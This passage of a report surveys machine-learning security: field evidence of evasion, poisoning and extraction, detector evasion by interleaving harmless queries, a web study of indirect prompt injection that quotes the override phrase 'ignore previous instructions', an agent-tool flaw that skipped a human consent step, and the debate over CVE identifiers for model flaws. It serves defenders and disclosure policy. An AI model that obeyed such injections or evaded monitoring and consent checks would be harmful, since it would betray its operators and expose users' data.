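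### Weaknesses around the model

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) had reached similar conclusions after attacks on a real product. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to the deployed systems they attacked, which had millions of users. They often found the flaw in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the models after it would process input they weren't built for, which an attacker could exploit. Making each model more accurate didn't fix this. The paper doesn't name the product or count the flaws, so it's hard to know how typical they were.

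They also found that some ordinary security practices don't transfer easily to machine learning. Web developers can strip dangerous characters from a form, but it's much harder to define an invalid photograph. A self-driving car should ignore a stop sign printed on a poster, yet image datasets generally give it the same label as a real one. Some systems also kept old models running because other software relied on data in the old format, so known weaknesses stayed in use for a long time. The team found it quicker to leave the model unchanged and put separate checks around it.

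Even attackers who knew a system thoroughly seldom succeeded on their first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, as a login page does after several wrong passwords. Later experiments by Eykholt and colleagues suggest how well this could work. They ran 100 gradient-based attacks on a classifier that already had adversarial training, and all 100 succeeded, after 21 queries on average. When the researchers added a detector that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new one was almost the same as an earlier one, only seven attacks succeeded before the alarm.

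The attackers did better when they put harmless queries between the suspicious ones. With 35 harmless queries in each gap, 25 attacks succeeded, and with longer gaps almost all did. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts. This kind of monitoring slows attackers more than it stops them, but an operator who controls access to a purchased model can add it without retraining anything.

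### The case for studying stronger attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that defenders may be missing the sophisticated attacks. They conclude that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet, and call for better forensic methods. The evidence may not have improved since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites their 2022 paper for this. It also gives reasons to think such attacks are rare in that field, because outsiders normally can't query the detector and can't change network traffic freely without breaking it.

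Another reply is that testing against a strong attacker is meant to show whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) assumes an attacker with a lot of computing power for this reason when it tests defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). A company that only tests a defence against weak attackers won't know what happens when attackers improve. However, the same paper calls human testers the most effective source of attacks, so the best attacks don't necessarily use gradients.

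Attackers who don't compute gradients could still find a weakness that gradients reveal, so a model isn't necessarily safe from them. Someone who wants to get malware past a detector could change the file at random, keep the version with the best score and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers this kind of attacker, whose strategy is otherwise much the same as that of the paper's gradient-based attack.

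Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a July 2022 Twitter argument about this between researchers and practitioners. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection and asked "why prioritize this one?" He also bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, an academic, replied that his group had never claimed to beat a complete antivirus product and had wanted to show that some ways of building a detector were much less secure than others.

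Both positions are reasonable. Berlin was thinking of mass attacks, while many papers assume a subtle, patient attacker. Testing against the worst case is a good way to decide whether to rely on a defence, but it doesn't help much in deciding which threat to deal with first.

### Prompt injection on the open web

All three of the main 2022 case studies involved systems that detect spam or phishing. Language models that read web pages offer a newer test, because researchers showed that indirect prompt injection worked in controlled settings before anyone measured it on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted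 these by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's hidden instructions | 13 |

Many of the people who placed these injections aren't attackers in the usual sense. In the main crawl, website operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep automated visitors from using the content. Almost all the injections used the crude method of telling the model to drop its current task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

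Most injections in web pages probably don't work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Compliance was 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. But a low rate can still matter if an agent reads thousands of pages. The trials also tested only summarising, and an agent that can send emails or look up customer records could do more damage if it complied.

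The study probably undercounts clever attacks, because the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and would miss an unusually worded instruction. They also searched public web content, while someone trying to steal a particular company's data might use an email or a document. The 13 attempts to obtain secrets are therefore a minimum for the sources searched, and don't show how common such attempts are elsewhere.

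These results support the claim that attackers prefer simple methods. The research is still relevant to practitioners, because researchers had already described the basic form of prompt injection that is now on real websites.

### Which research attacks have appeared

Evasion is well documented outside the laboratory, mostly in simple forms. Besides the phishing pages, Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters who in 2018 attacked a Chinese face-recognition system used for tax. They used a deepfake app to animate photographs of faces, fed the videos in through a modified phone that bypassed the camera, and issued fake invoices through a shell company. A description of the phone would help an analyst prevent such fraud more than a formula for changing pixels would. Criminal use of evasion with computed gradients remains unconfirmed.

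Attackers have also used poisoning in practice, against the chatbot Tay and, through mass emails, against Gmail's spam filter. In both cases they used a channel through which the system was already learning from the public. Neither attack involved the hidden triggers studied in many papers on backdoors.

In the clearest case of model extraction in these sources, security researchers copied a model belonging to the email security company Proofpoint, which included the model's scores in email headers. The researchers sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to work out how to evade the original. This shows that extraction can work against a commercial product, but not that criminals do it.

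There is even less evidence about membership inference. Apruzzese and colleagues searched for evasion and Khodayari and colleagues for prompt injection, so neither study can show that extraction or membership inference is rare. Victims might not notice either attack, because the attacker only has to submit queries and read the answers, as any customer would.

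## Whether a flaw in a model can be recorded as a vulnerability

Operators learn of most ordinary flaws through CVE identifiers, which their scanners match to installed software. They could learn of attacks on models the same way if weaknesses in models counted as vulnerabilities, but security specialists disagree about whether they do. A good test case is VU#425163, a note that CERT/CC published in March 2020.

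### A note about a whole class of models

Most CERT/CC notes describe flaws in particular products, but VU#425163 covers every neural-network classifier trained by gradient descent, because all of them are open to evasion. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error.

The note also puts this formally. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the expected loss E[L(f(θ, x), y)], where x is an input, y its correct label and L a measure of error. The true minimum is often too hard to compute, so gradient descent finds a good enough approximation, θ̂. The attacker can then take an input x that the model labels y and find another input x′ for which

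‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

where y′ is a different label of the attacker's choice.

CERT/CC called ε arbitrary and gave no value for it. If ε is very large, every useful classifier is vulnerable, because x′ can be a picture of something else. If ε is tiny, an ordinary network will give x and x′ the same label for almost every x. So nobody can say whether a particular model is vulnerable, or whether a repair has worked, without deciding how large a change matters for the model's intended use.

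The harm also depends on what the model is used for. CERT/CC gave three examples: audio clips that a speech recogniser transcribes as whatever the attacker chooses, eyeglass frames that make face recognition software identify the wearer as someone else, and road stickers that made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes on a closed course in 2019. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

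CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, using free libraries to test models against known attacks, and adding ordinary layers of protection around the model. It also warned that cleaning up inputs or hiding gradients fails once the attacker knows about the defense. The advice was generic, so CERT/CC notified no vendors.

By contrast, CVE-2024-3303 records an ordinary flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss issues. The record, which appears in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue.

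| Question | CVE-2024-3303 | VU#425163 |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | GitLab EE | None named |
| Which version? | 16.0 to before 17.6.5, 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and 17.8 to before 17.8.2 | Any neural-network classifier trained by gradient descent |
| Which violated policy? | Private issues stay private | Depends on what the classifier is for |
| Which fix? | Update to an unaffected version | No specific practical solution known |

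Someone who runs GitLab can respond to a vulnerability in it by checking the version number and updating, but a reader of VU#425163 has to find out how the models in their products work, which vendors don't usually disclose.

### Testing the note against the CVE rules

Spring and colleagues, who include three of the note's four authors, wrote a paper on what would happen if flaws like this one received CVE identifiers. They checked VU#425163 against the rules that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) followed in 2020.

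A CNA had to accept something as a vulnerability if the product's owner did, but gradient descent has no owner. A CNA was also supposed to accept anything that violated a product's security policy, and Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy. For example, if a face-recognition lock is meant to admit at most one stranger in 10,000, an attacker who can get in at will has violated its policy. Finally, a CNA could accept any report of a flaw with a negative impact, and this flaw seemed likely to harm at least some systems.

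The next question was how many identifiers to assign. If shared functionality can be used securely, each product that gets it wrong needs its own identifier. For example, floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, produces known errors, but programmers know how to deal with them. If there is no secure way to use the functionality, a single identifier covers every product. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the rules called for a single identifier for VU#425163. One precedent was CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of data. MD5, however, has a published specification from a standards body.

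Several CERT/CC analysts, including some of the paper's authors, still thought the flaw might fit better in CWE, the list of weakness types. They worried that nobody owned the algorithm and that attackers couldn't reach every model trained with it. They also pointed out that many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier. That wasn't possible here because the only known remedy was layers of protection. The paper makes no final recommendation.

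CWE already had an entry for this type of attack, CWE-1039, but it doesn't tell an operator which installed product has the problem.

### What an identifier would do for an operator

Suppose CERT/CC had assigned the identifier anyway. Someone would then have to give the flaw a severity score under CVSS, which asks for the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues worked through it:

- The attacker can work over a network, automate the attack, and needs neither a login nor any action by a user.
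- Fooling the model can change the behaviour of the car or robot around it, which CVSS counts as a change of scope.
- A wrong label damages integrity, and a car crash damages availability.

The CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality. The same score would apply to a classifier that sorts holiday photos. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault, and people also criticise it for handling medical devices and industrial control systems badly. The published note shows a base score of 0 only because its severity fields are blank.

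Matching the identifier to installed systems would be harder still. There was no list of which products used which algorithms, and vendors might refuse to provide one because they considered their choice of algorithm a trade secret. A scanner couldn't find the flaw either, so the identifier would have no practical effect unless staff marked the affected systems in their inventory by hand. Even then, there might be no fix to install.

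A more moderate but still useful outcome is that owners discover they are running more vulnerable systems than they thought, and reconsider whether they need those systems or how to protect them. For example, an organisation that uses face recognition to unlock a door could add a PIN without waiting for researchers to solve the underlying problem.

Spring and colleagues also expected a conflict over timing. Researchers who study attacks on models usually publish without warning the people who make or use the models, which goes against coordinated disclosure. If such a paper led to an identifier for a widely used product, the vendor would have had no time to prepare. Spring and colleagues still saw some value in identifiers as a way to get researchers and system owners talking. Most earlier efforts had tried to teach system owners the researchers' vocabulary, but through identifiers researchers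 would learn some of the vocabulary of operational security.

### Identifiers for single models

An identifier could instead refer to one trained model. This solves part of the problem because a model, unlike an algorithm, is a file that can have a version and a publisher. Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two popular systems for detecting people in images, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

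CVE-tee would allow more specific advice than VU#425163. A security camera operator could require everyone on site to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images. Making a heat pattern that fools a camera is much harder than printing a T-shirt.

If flaws in models were assigned CVEs, every release would come with at least one open CVE, because every trained model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences. Most of these CVEs would probably have severity scores above 9. Researchers might stop sharing models if they saw a CVE as discrediting their work. People also copy and retrain models, so someone would have to decide which models derived from YOLOv2, for example, were similar enough to share its identifier.

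Spring and colleagues expected flaws in models to add no more than several hundred CVE records a year, compared with about 20,000 CVEs of all kinds in 2019. That estimate now looks low if retrained copies need their own records, since nearly half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey retrained someone else's model.

At least one CVE already seems to concern a model. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by improving its machine-learning models. The case involved a product, a vendor and a clear policy that strangers shouldn't be able to unlock the phone. Apple didn't publish details of the fix, so it's hard to know how closely it resembled a normal patch. Still, the case suggests that some weaknesses in models can fit the CVE system.

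### The case for keeping identifiers out of models

The chip and software company NVIDIA takes nearly that position. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for an identifier. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. VU#425163 fails the second test because it describes something true of a whole class of models.

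NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. If the website passes the commands on, the database runs them. The database is working properly, and the flaw is in the website, which failed to separate the commands from ordinary text. NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by a manipulated input is also computing what its parameters specify, and that the surrounding application should have restricted access or detected the attack. It applies the same argument to model extraction and membership inference.

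This argument is strongest for unsafe model files. A program that loads a saved model deserialises it, turning the stored bytes back into working objects. Python's pickle format lets a file run code during this step, so loading a malicious model can give an attacker control of the machine. A safer file format would help in a way that better training wouldn't, so the identifier belongs to the software that loads the file.

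Recent CVE records also support this. In August 2026, a record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing described a flaw in Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents. One of them runs Python code and normally asks a human for consent first. An attacker's prompt could send the request through another tool, with a setting that skipped the consent step. Version 0.8.5 fixes this, and operators only need to know that version number. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but an attacker who fools it can no longer skip the consent step this way.

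The comparison with SQL injection is weaker for prompt injection in general. Web developers have a reliable way to keep database commands separate from text, so a developer who doesn't use it has made a mistake. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, so a developer can do everything currently possible and still have an application that attackers can manipulate. Advice to limit what the application can do is good, but following it doesn't correct a mistake.

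NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that an attacker has poisoned so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. Users can look for that specific file and delete it. Even then, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from will often work better than a CVE.

### Where the positions part

The current CVE rules only partly settle whether a flaw in a model can be recorded as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, forbid CNAs to accept or refuse a case solely because it involves AI. They define a vulnerability partly by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, as NVIDIA does. But their definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so it leaves more room than NVIDIA's for a model that works as designed and still lets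 an attacker in.

**Statistical behaviour.** All classifiers make some mistakes, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that something is broken. Under the CVE Program rules, CNAs shouldn't normally treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. When phishers blurred company logos to confuse a commercial detector, the bypass probably wouldn't have qualified for a CVE. The rules make an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, and CERT/CC came close to claiming this when it wrote that an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it. But a spam filter that misses some spam is still useful. Whether the exception applies depends on how often the model fails under attack and what it protects, and the rules give no threshold.

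**Absence of a patch.** NVIDIA sees CVEs as a way to track separate, fixable weaknesses. Under the CVE rules, though, CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. In *Securing AI* (2022), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure has to change because patches for machine learning are often expensive and incomplete. They compare many of these systems to old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, which need more attention from their users. They want disclosures to focus on mitigations and to inform users and their security teams as well as vendors. They also think this would lead finders to report some flaws they otherwise wouldn't.

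VU#425163 mostly fits this advice, although it came two years earlier. It is written for anyone who uses a classifier and offers ways to reduce the risk. Lohn and Hoffman also want more working exploits, because an organisation with its own version of a model may have to attack it to learn whether it is vulnerable. They found that most such exploits were fragile and served more as warnings than as real threats. That was reasonable in 2022, but the GitLab flaw shows that prompt injection can expose private data in an ordinary product.

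**Flaws shared by many models.** Under the current CVE Program rules, a flaw in shared functionality still gets one identifier if there is no secure way to use that functionality, and separate identifiers if there is or if the CNA isn't sure. Spring and colleagues based their conclusion on the same distinction, but they considered whether anyone could *train* a model securely. The rule is about *use*, and a classifier that only receives trusted inputs may be safe to use. On that reading, each product that exposes its classifier to attackers without enough protection would need its own identifier. This is close to NVIDIA's position, and it seems the better reading because attackers can't reach every model.

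Some flaws affect only one organisation. Lohn and Hoffman note that systems often adapt to each user, so a vulnerability in one copy may not exist in another. The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as a bank's in-house fraud model. A CVE for that model would be of little use to anyone else, but the bank's staff still need some way to learn about the type of attack.

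Responsibility for a flaw is less clear with a model than with ordinary software, where the supplier usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier and then writes the patch. With a purchased model, the company that trained it may be the only one that can retrain it, while the application's developer controls what it can reach and the customer decides where to use it. Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from vendors towards users. NVIDIA puts most of it on application and framework developers. This suits companies that publish models, as NVIDIA does, though NVIDIA also makes frameworks that would receive some of the identifiers. Neither approach gives model makers much reason to produce models that are harder to fool, but a CVE against the model itself might, if customers noticed it.

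### Flaws without an attacker

Even a generous reading of the CVE Program rules leaves out many of the ways a model can fail, because behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability. It could be a security problem if someone wears printed glasses to make a face-recognition system identify them as another person. The same mistake usually isn't a security problem when the system makes it about an ordinary visitor because it saw too few similar faces in training, even though the person at the door may suffer the same harm in both cases.

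Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee have proposed a parallel system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for model flaws beyond security. The main argument is that a finder shouldn't have to invent an attacker to get a report accepted. People who discover that a medical model fails for some patients need somewhere to send the evidence, and the model's users need to hear about it. A separate system could also accept evidence about error rates, which is hard to fit into a record designed for software versions. For VU#425163, a report could state how often one model fails under a given size of change, without claiming that the model is simply vulnerable or safe.

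A new system for recording model flaws would still need a standard for what the model is supposed to do. A translation model that gives bad medical advice may be operating outside its intended use, and its maker could avoid many reports by defining that use narrowly. If outsiders set the standard, the maker may reject it. The system would also start without the scanners and patching rules that make people act on CVEs. Organisers have tried flaw disclosure at the hacker conference DEF CON, but AVID, an existing database for AI failures, has stopped taking new vulnerability entries.

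*Mind the Gap*, an early version of a position paper on AI security incidents, argues more broadly that established vulnerability disclosure and AI security are drifting apart. This is a good argument for flaws in the models themselves, because a hosted model can change before anyone finishes a report about it, and researchers may have no obvious vendor to tell. But the GitLab and Amazon records show the established system handling prompt injection in applications, with version numbers and fixes. The gap is much wider for a model flaw like VU#425163 than for an application flaw like a missing consent check.

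### What the CVE programme has decided

The programme has been trying to draw its own line since 2024. That year it revised its rules to stop distinguishing between types of technology, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024). An informal series of meetings on AI grew into a working group, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August list the topics it was discussing:

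- Flaws in AI tools, which the group considered straightforward, since CNAs already know how to handle flaws in software.
- Poor output, and whether it is ever a vulnerability.
- Use outside a model's training, as when a company applies a medical model to business problems.
- Versions of online services that change daily or even more often, so that a record may not correspond to anything a user can still find.

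In December, a Board member wanted the limits settled urgently, warning that outside organisations might otherwise decide what CVE covered (CVE Program, 2024). The group then surveyed its members about specific cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January call the results "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still working out how to distinguish a model from a system, an architecture and a set of parameters. Its members had volunteered to work on this question and still disagreed, which suggests that better explanations of the rules won't be enough.

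By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe its focus as prompt injection and deserialisation bugs, the flaw behind unsafe model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. But the minutes include no test for when a prompt injection should get a CVE identifier. The Board wanted clearer guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

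There doesn't seem to be a published version as of October 2026, though one may have appeared without much notice. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July, for which more than 700 people registered, but it was about using AI to find vulnerabilities. CNAs that receive a report about a model therefore have to rely mainly on the general CVE Program rules and their own judgement. Under those rules, CNAs that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss the problem under a common name. The CNA must still name at least one product that is or might be affected, which VU#425163 does not do.

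## What the vulnerability databases contain

The databases now contain thousands of records about AI products, and CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) continue to assign identifiers even though specialists disagree about whether a model can have a vulnerability. Most records describe ordinary bugs in the software around a model, which an operator can usually fix with an update. Records of attacks on the models themselves are much rarer, and it's often less clear what an operator should do about them.

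### How many records concern AI

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used language-model agents to label about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 as "non-AI", "AI supply chain" (ordinary flaws in the software used to build and run AI) or "adversarial AI". The agents followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. They then matched the adversarial records to the attack types in the 2025 NIST taxonomy.

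Only 1.57% of the records, or about 2,010, concerned AI. About 1,340 of these (1.05% of all records) were supply chain flaws and about 670 (0.52%) were adversarial. More than 11,000 research papers on adversarial attacks appeared in roughly the same years. The two numbers needn't match, since many papers test an attack on a model that nobody sells. But someone who follows only CVE records will hear about very little of this research.

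Adversarial disclosures became more frequent from 2024, but some attack types in the NIST taxonomy still had few records. Maugeri wants researchers to study these types more and report them in more detail. The records may be scarce because few products have such flaws, or because people who find them don't think to request a CVE identifier.

The adversarial figure is also quite sensitive to mistakes by the language models, because the agents were looking for something very rare. Suppose the true share of adversarial records is p, the agents catch a fraction s of them, and they wrongly pick out a fraction f of all the other records. The share they report is then

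q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Maugeri's q, the share of records the agents flagged as adversarial, is 0.52%. If the agents caught 90% of the adversarial records (s) and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others (f), the true number of adversarial records would be about 460. If they caught 70% and wrongly flagged 0.05%, it would be about 860. These error rates are only examples, but in both cases the agents would have judged more than 99.7% of the records correctly.

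A second agent can catch careless mistakes but can't supply facts missing from the record, and CVE descriptions are often only a few sentences long. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full text of vendors' advisories and related weakness entries. The breakdown by attack type is probably less reliable than the total. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented related research in which language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE type, and sometimes picked the wrong type from the right family.

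### Why the totals differ

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. They searched 330,239 records for keywords and had a language model check the results. Part of the difference from Maugeri's count comes from timing. They found 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, while Maugeri's total of 128,000 records suggests that his data stop early that year. But they also found 3,383 for 2021 to 2024, far more than Maugeri's count of about 2,010.

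The total reported by Girnus and colleagues depends heavily on what they include. They put 3,127 of their records in a category for graphics processors and AI hardware, which includes NVIDIA's drivers. A bug in a graphics driver matters to a company that trains models, but it may also affect someone who only plays games. Without this category, 2,959 records remain.

Other security companies define AI vulnerabilities more narrowly. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, leaving out secondary tools. It found four for 2024, all involving prompt injection, whereas Girnus and colleagues found 1,583. Expel, which monitors customers' systems for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI vendors.

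| Source | What counts | Period | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |
| Maugeri | Adversarial flaws only | 2021–2025 | About 670 |
| Expel | Flaws in the products of 50 AI vendors | Up to 2026 | More than 1,250 |
| Maugeri | Adversarial and supply chain flaws | 2021–2025 | About 2,010 |
| Girnus and colleagues | All categories except hardware | 2018–2025 | 2,959 |
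| Girnus and colleagues | All categories | 2018–2025 | 6,086 |

The largest count is reasonable for someone who has to keep AI servers patched, but Maugeri's 670 is the most relevant to whether research on attacks against models ends up in the CVE list.

Growth in these counts is also hard to interpret. The number of AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mostly because Google audited TensorFlow, its toolkit for building models, not because TensorFlow had become less secure. Girnus and colleagues recognise this, but they also take a recent shift towards flaws in applications as a sign that attackers are following AI into production. CVEs can't show that, because they record where people found flaws, not where attackers used them.

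Girnus and colleagues had a weakness type for only 664 of their 6,086 records. Among those, the most common type was cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in another user's browser. Code injection and unsafe deserialisation came next. None of the ten most common types is specific to machine learning.

### Exploited flaws and the scanners that miss them

Expel found evidence of exploitation for about 53 (4.2%) of the CVEs it tracks. It uses "evidence" loosely, to include published demonstrations and changes in a score that predicts whether attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. For example, Expel's table lists a demonstration on GitHub as the evidence for one flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The share with confirmed attacks is therefore probably below 4.2%, although some attacks will have gone unnoticed.

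One clear case is CVE-2026-33017, a code-injection flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March 2026. Langflow 1.9.0 fixes it.

Scanners should work well for flaws like this, which have an identifier, a version number and a fix. Expel looked at whether three major scanner companies (Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7) had published checks for the most exploited flaws in ten AI products. Most products had three flaws in the comparison, making nine combinations of flaw and scanner for each.

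| Product | Share of combinations covered |
|---|---|
| Langflow, Ollama | 100% |
| LiteLLM, n8n | 78% |
| Claude, Gradio, LangChain, OpenClaw | 44% |
| Flowise | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 22% |

These figures are rough and may be too low. Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers, and Expel looked at only one family of Tenable's checks, although other Tenable products also cover AI flaws. Expel also gives LiteLLM's coverage as 89% elsewhere on the same page. Still, a clean scan doesn't prove that an AI product has no known flaws.

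### What an operator could do about the Proofpoint flaw

One of the earliest CVE records of an attack on a model is CVE-2019-20634, published on 30 March 2020. It covers the case in which security researchers copied a Proofpoint spam model using the scores in email headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes the conditions that make this possible:

1. The attacker sends many emails to addresses that don't exist at the target organisation.
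2. Proofpoint's product scores each email, writes the score into a header and passes the email on.
3. The organisation's own mail server can't deliver the email, so it sends back a bounce message that includes the header.
4. The attacker trains a copy of the model on the emails and their scores, then uses the copy to write emails that will score well.

An operator who looked up this flaw in the NVD would learn which product was affected and roughly what an attacker could do. The other details are less helpful. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the flaw as affecting Proofpoint Email Protection "through 2019-09-08", which suggests that a later update fixed it, but Proofpoint says that all versions are affected.

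MITRE's original record for CVE-2019-20634 lists the problem type as "n/a". NIST later added CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", a general category for code that compares two things wrongly. That category has little to do with the attack and wouldn't help anyone prevent it.

The severity score is also debatable. Proofpoint gave the flaw 3.7 out of 10, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same number in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). Proofpoint assumed a small loss of confidentiality, because email scores leak out, and no loss of integrity. That accounts for copying the model but not for the spam an attacker might then get past it. Spring and colleagues scored evasion of neural networks in general at 10.0, so CVSS scores for attacks on models can vary widely.

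Proofpoint argues the practical risk is small. It updates its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also use a second scoring engine that adapts to each recipient in real time. It also says the copied model detects only spam, not viruses or other malware. These points are plausible, but they come from the vendor, and its response includes no test results.

The NVD record is still useful because it links to Proofpoint's advice. Customers can turn on Recipient Verification, which blocks email to invalid addresses before it reaches the server that would bounce it. They can also remove the score header, and Proofpoint says doing so doesn't make the filter less effective. Neither step requires retraining the model. An administrator can check for the problem by emailing a made-up address from outside and reading the bounce message. A scanner that only looks up version numbers would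 miss the problem, because the risk depends on how the customer has set up the product.

### AVID before and after its rebuild

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a more specialised alternative, run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit. Its definition of a vulnerability is much broader than the CVE Program's. According to AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the definition includes unintentional failures such as demographic bias and poor-quality datasets, so a finder doesn't need to describe an attacker.

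AVID contains two types of record, according to Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1*. A "vulnerability" describes a general way in which AI can fail, and a "report" documents one example of it with measurements or other evidence. AVID also sorts failures by effect (security, ethics or performance), which is intended for auditors, and by the stage of development at which they arise, which is intended for developers.

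One report describes a language model that rates the sentiment of text. The model gave the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" different ratings depending on the country. A developer could repeat this test on their own model in minutes. A result like this would not qualify for the CVE list because it has no security impact.

AVID started with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports, and grew slowly. Krawczyk and colleagues later found 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its website. AVID had added no vulnerabilities after 2023, and only two of the reports were from 2025. Since each vulnerability can have several reports, a mature database should have more reports than vulnerabilities. AVID had four times as many vulnerabilities as reports, so most of the vulnerabilities can't have had their own report documenting an example.

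In March 2026, AVID announced a rebuild with 277 new reports. According to Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, they came from:

- CVE records about software used to build general-purpose AI, collected from a security digest
- CVE records about OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant
- Automated tests of language models, including scans for jailbreaks
- Failures reported by companies such as Wiz and Mindgard

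The reports based on CVE records make AI flaws easier to find by collecting them in one place, but they don't cover any that the CVE list missed. The test results add new information, because a model's tendency to obey harmful prompts wouldn't normally get a CVE identifier. Someone choosing between two models could compare their results if the tests were the same and neither model has changed since.

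AVID has also stopped adding vulnerabilities for now and files everything new as a report. Majumdar says this is because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to work with other organisations on a definition. The same disagreement has slowed the CVE Program. Filing reports lets AVID keep collecting evidence, but nobody is grouping the new examples under a shared entry. An operator may therefore find several reports of similar failures without learning that they are the same problem.

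The rebuilt AVID accepts new material only about general-purpose AI, which includes generative models, chat assistants, agents, and the tools for building them. It no longer accepts material about fraud detectors, malware detectors, spam filters, or face-recognition systems. AVID has kept its older entries, with a note that they date from when its scope was wider.

Majumdar argues that many of the serious failures now happen in whole systems built on general-purpose models. AVID's narrower focus is understandable for a small organisation that had gathered ten reports in more than three years. But some of the best-documented attacks outside the laboratory were on phishing detectors, spam filters and face recognition. If the Proofpoint attack happened today, it could still get a CVE identifier, but it would be outside AVID's scope for new reports.

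Models that companies build for themselves, such as a bank's in-house fraud model, now have no obvious place in either database. If the bank discovers a way to fool its model, other banks' models may have the same weakness, but those banks would have to learn of it some other way.

### Flaws that AI finds

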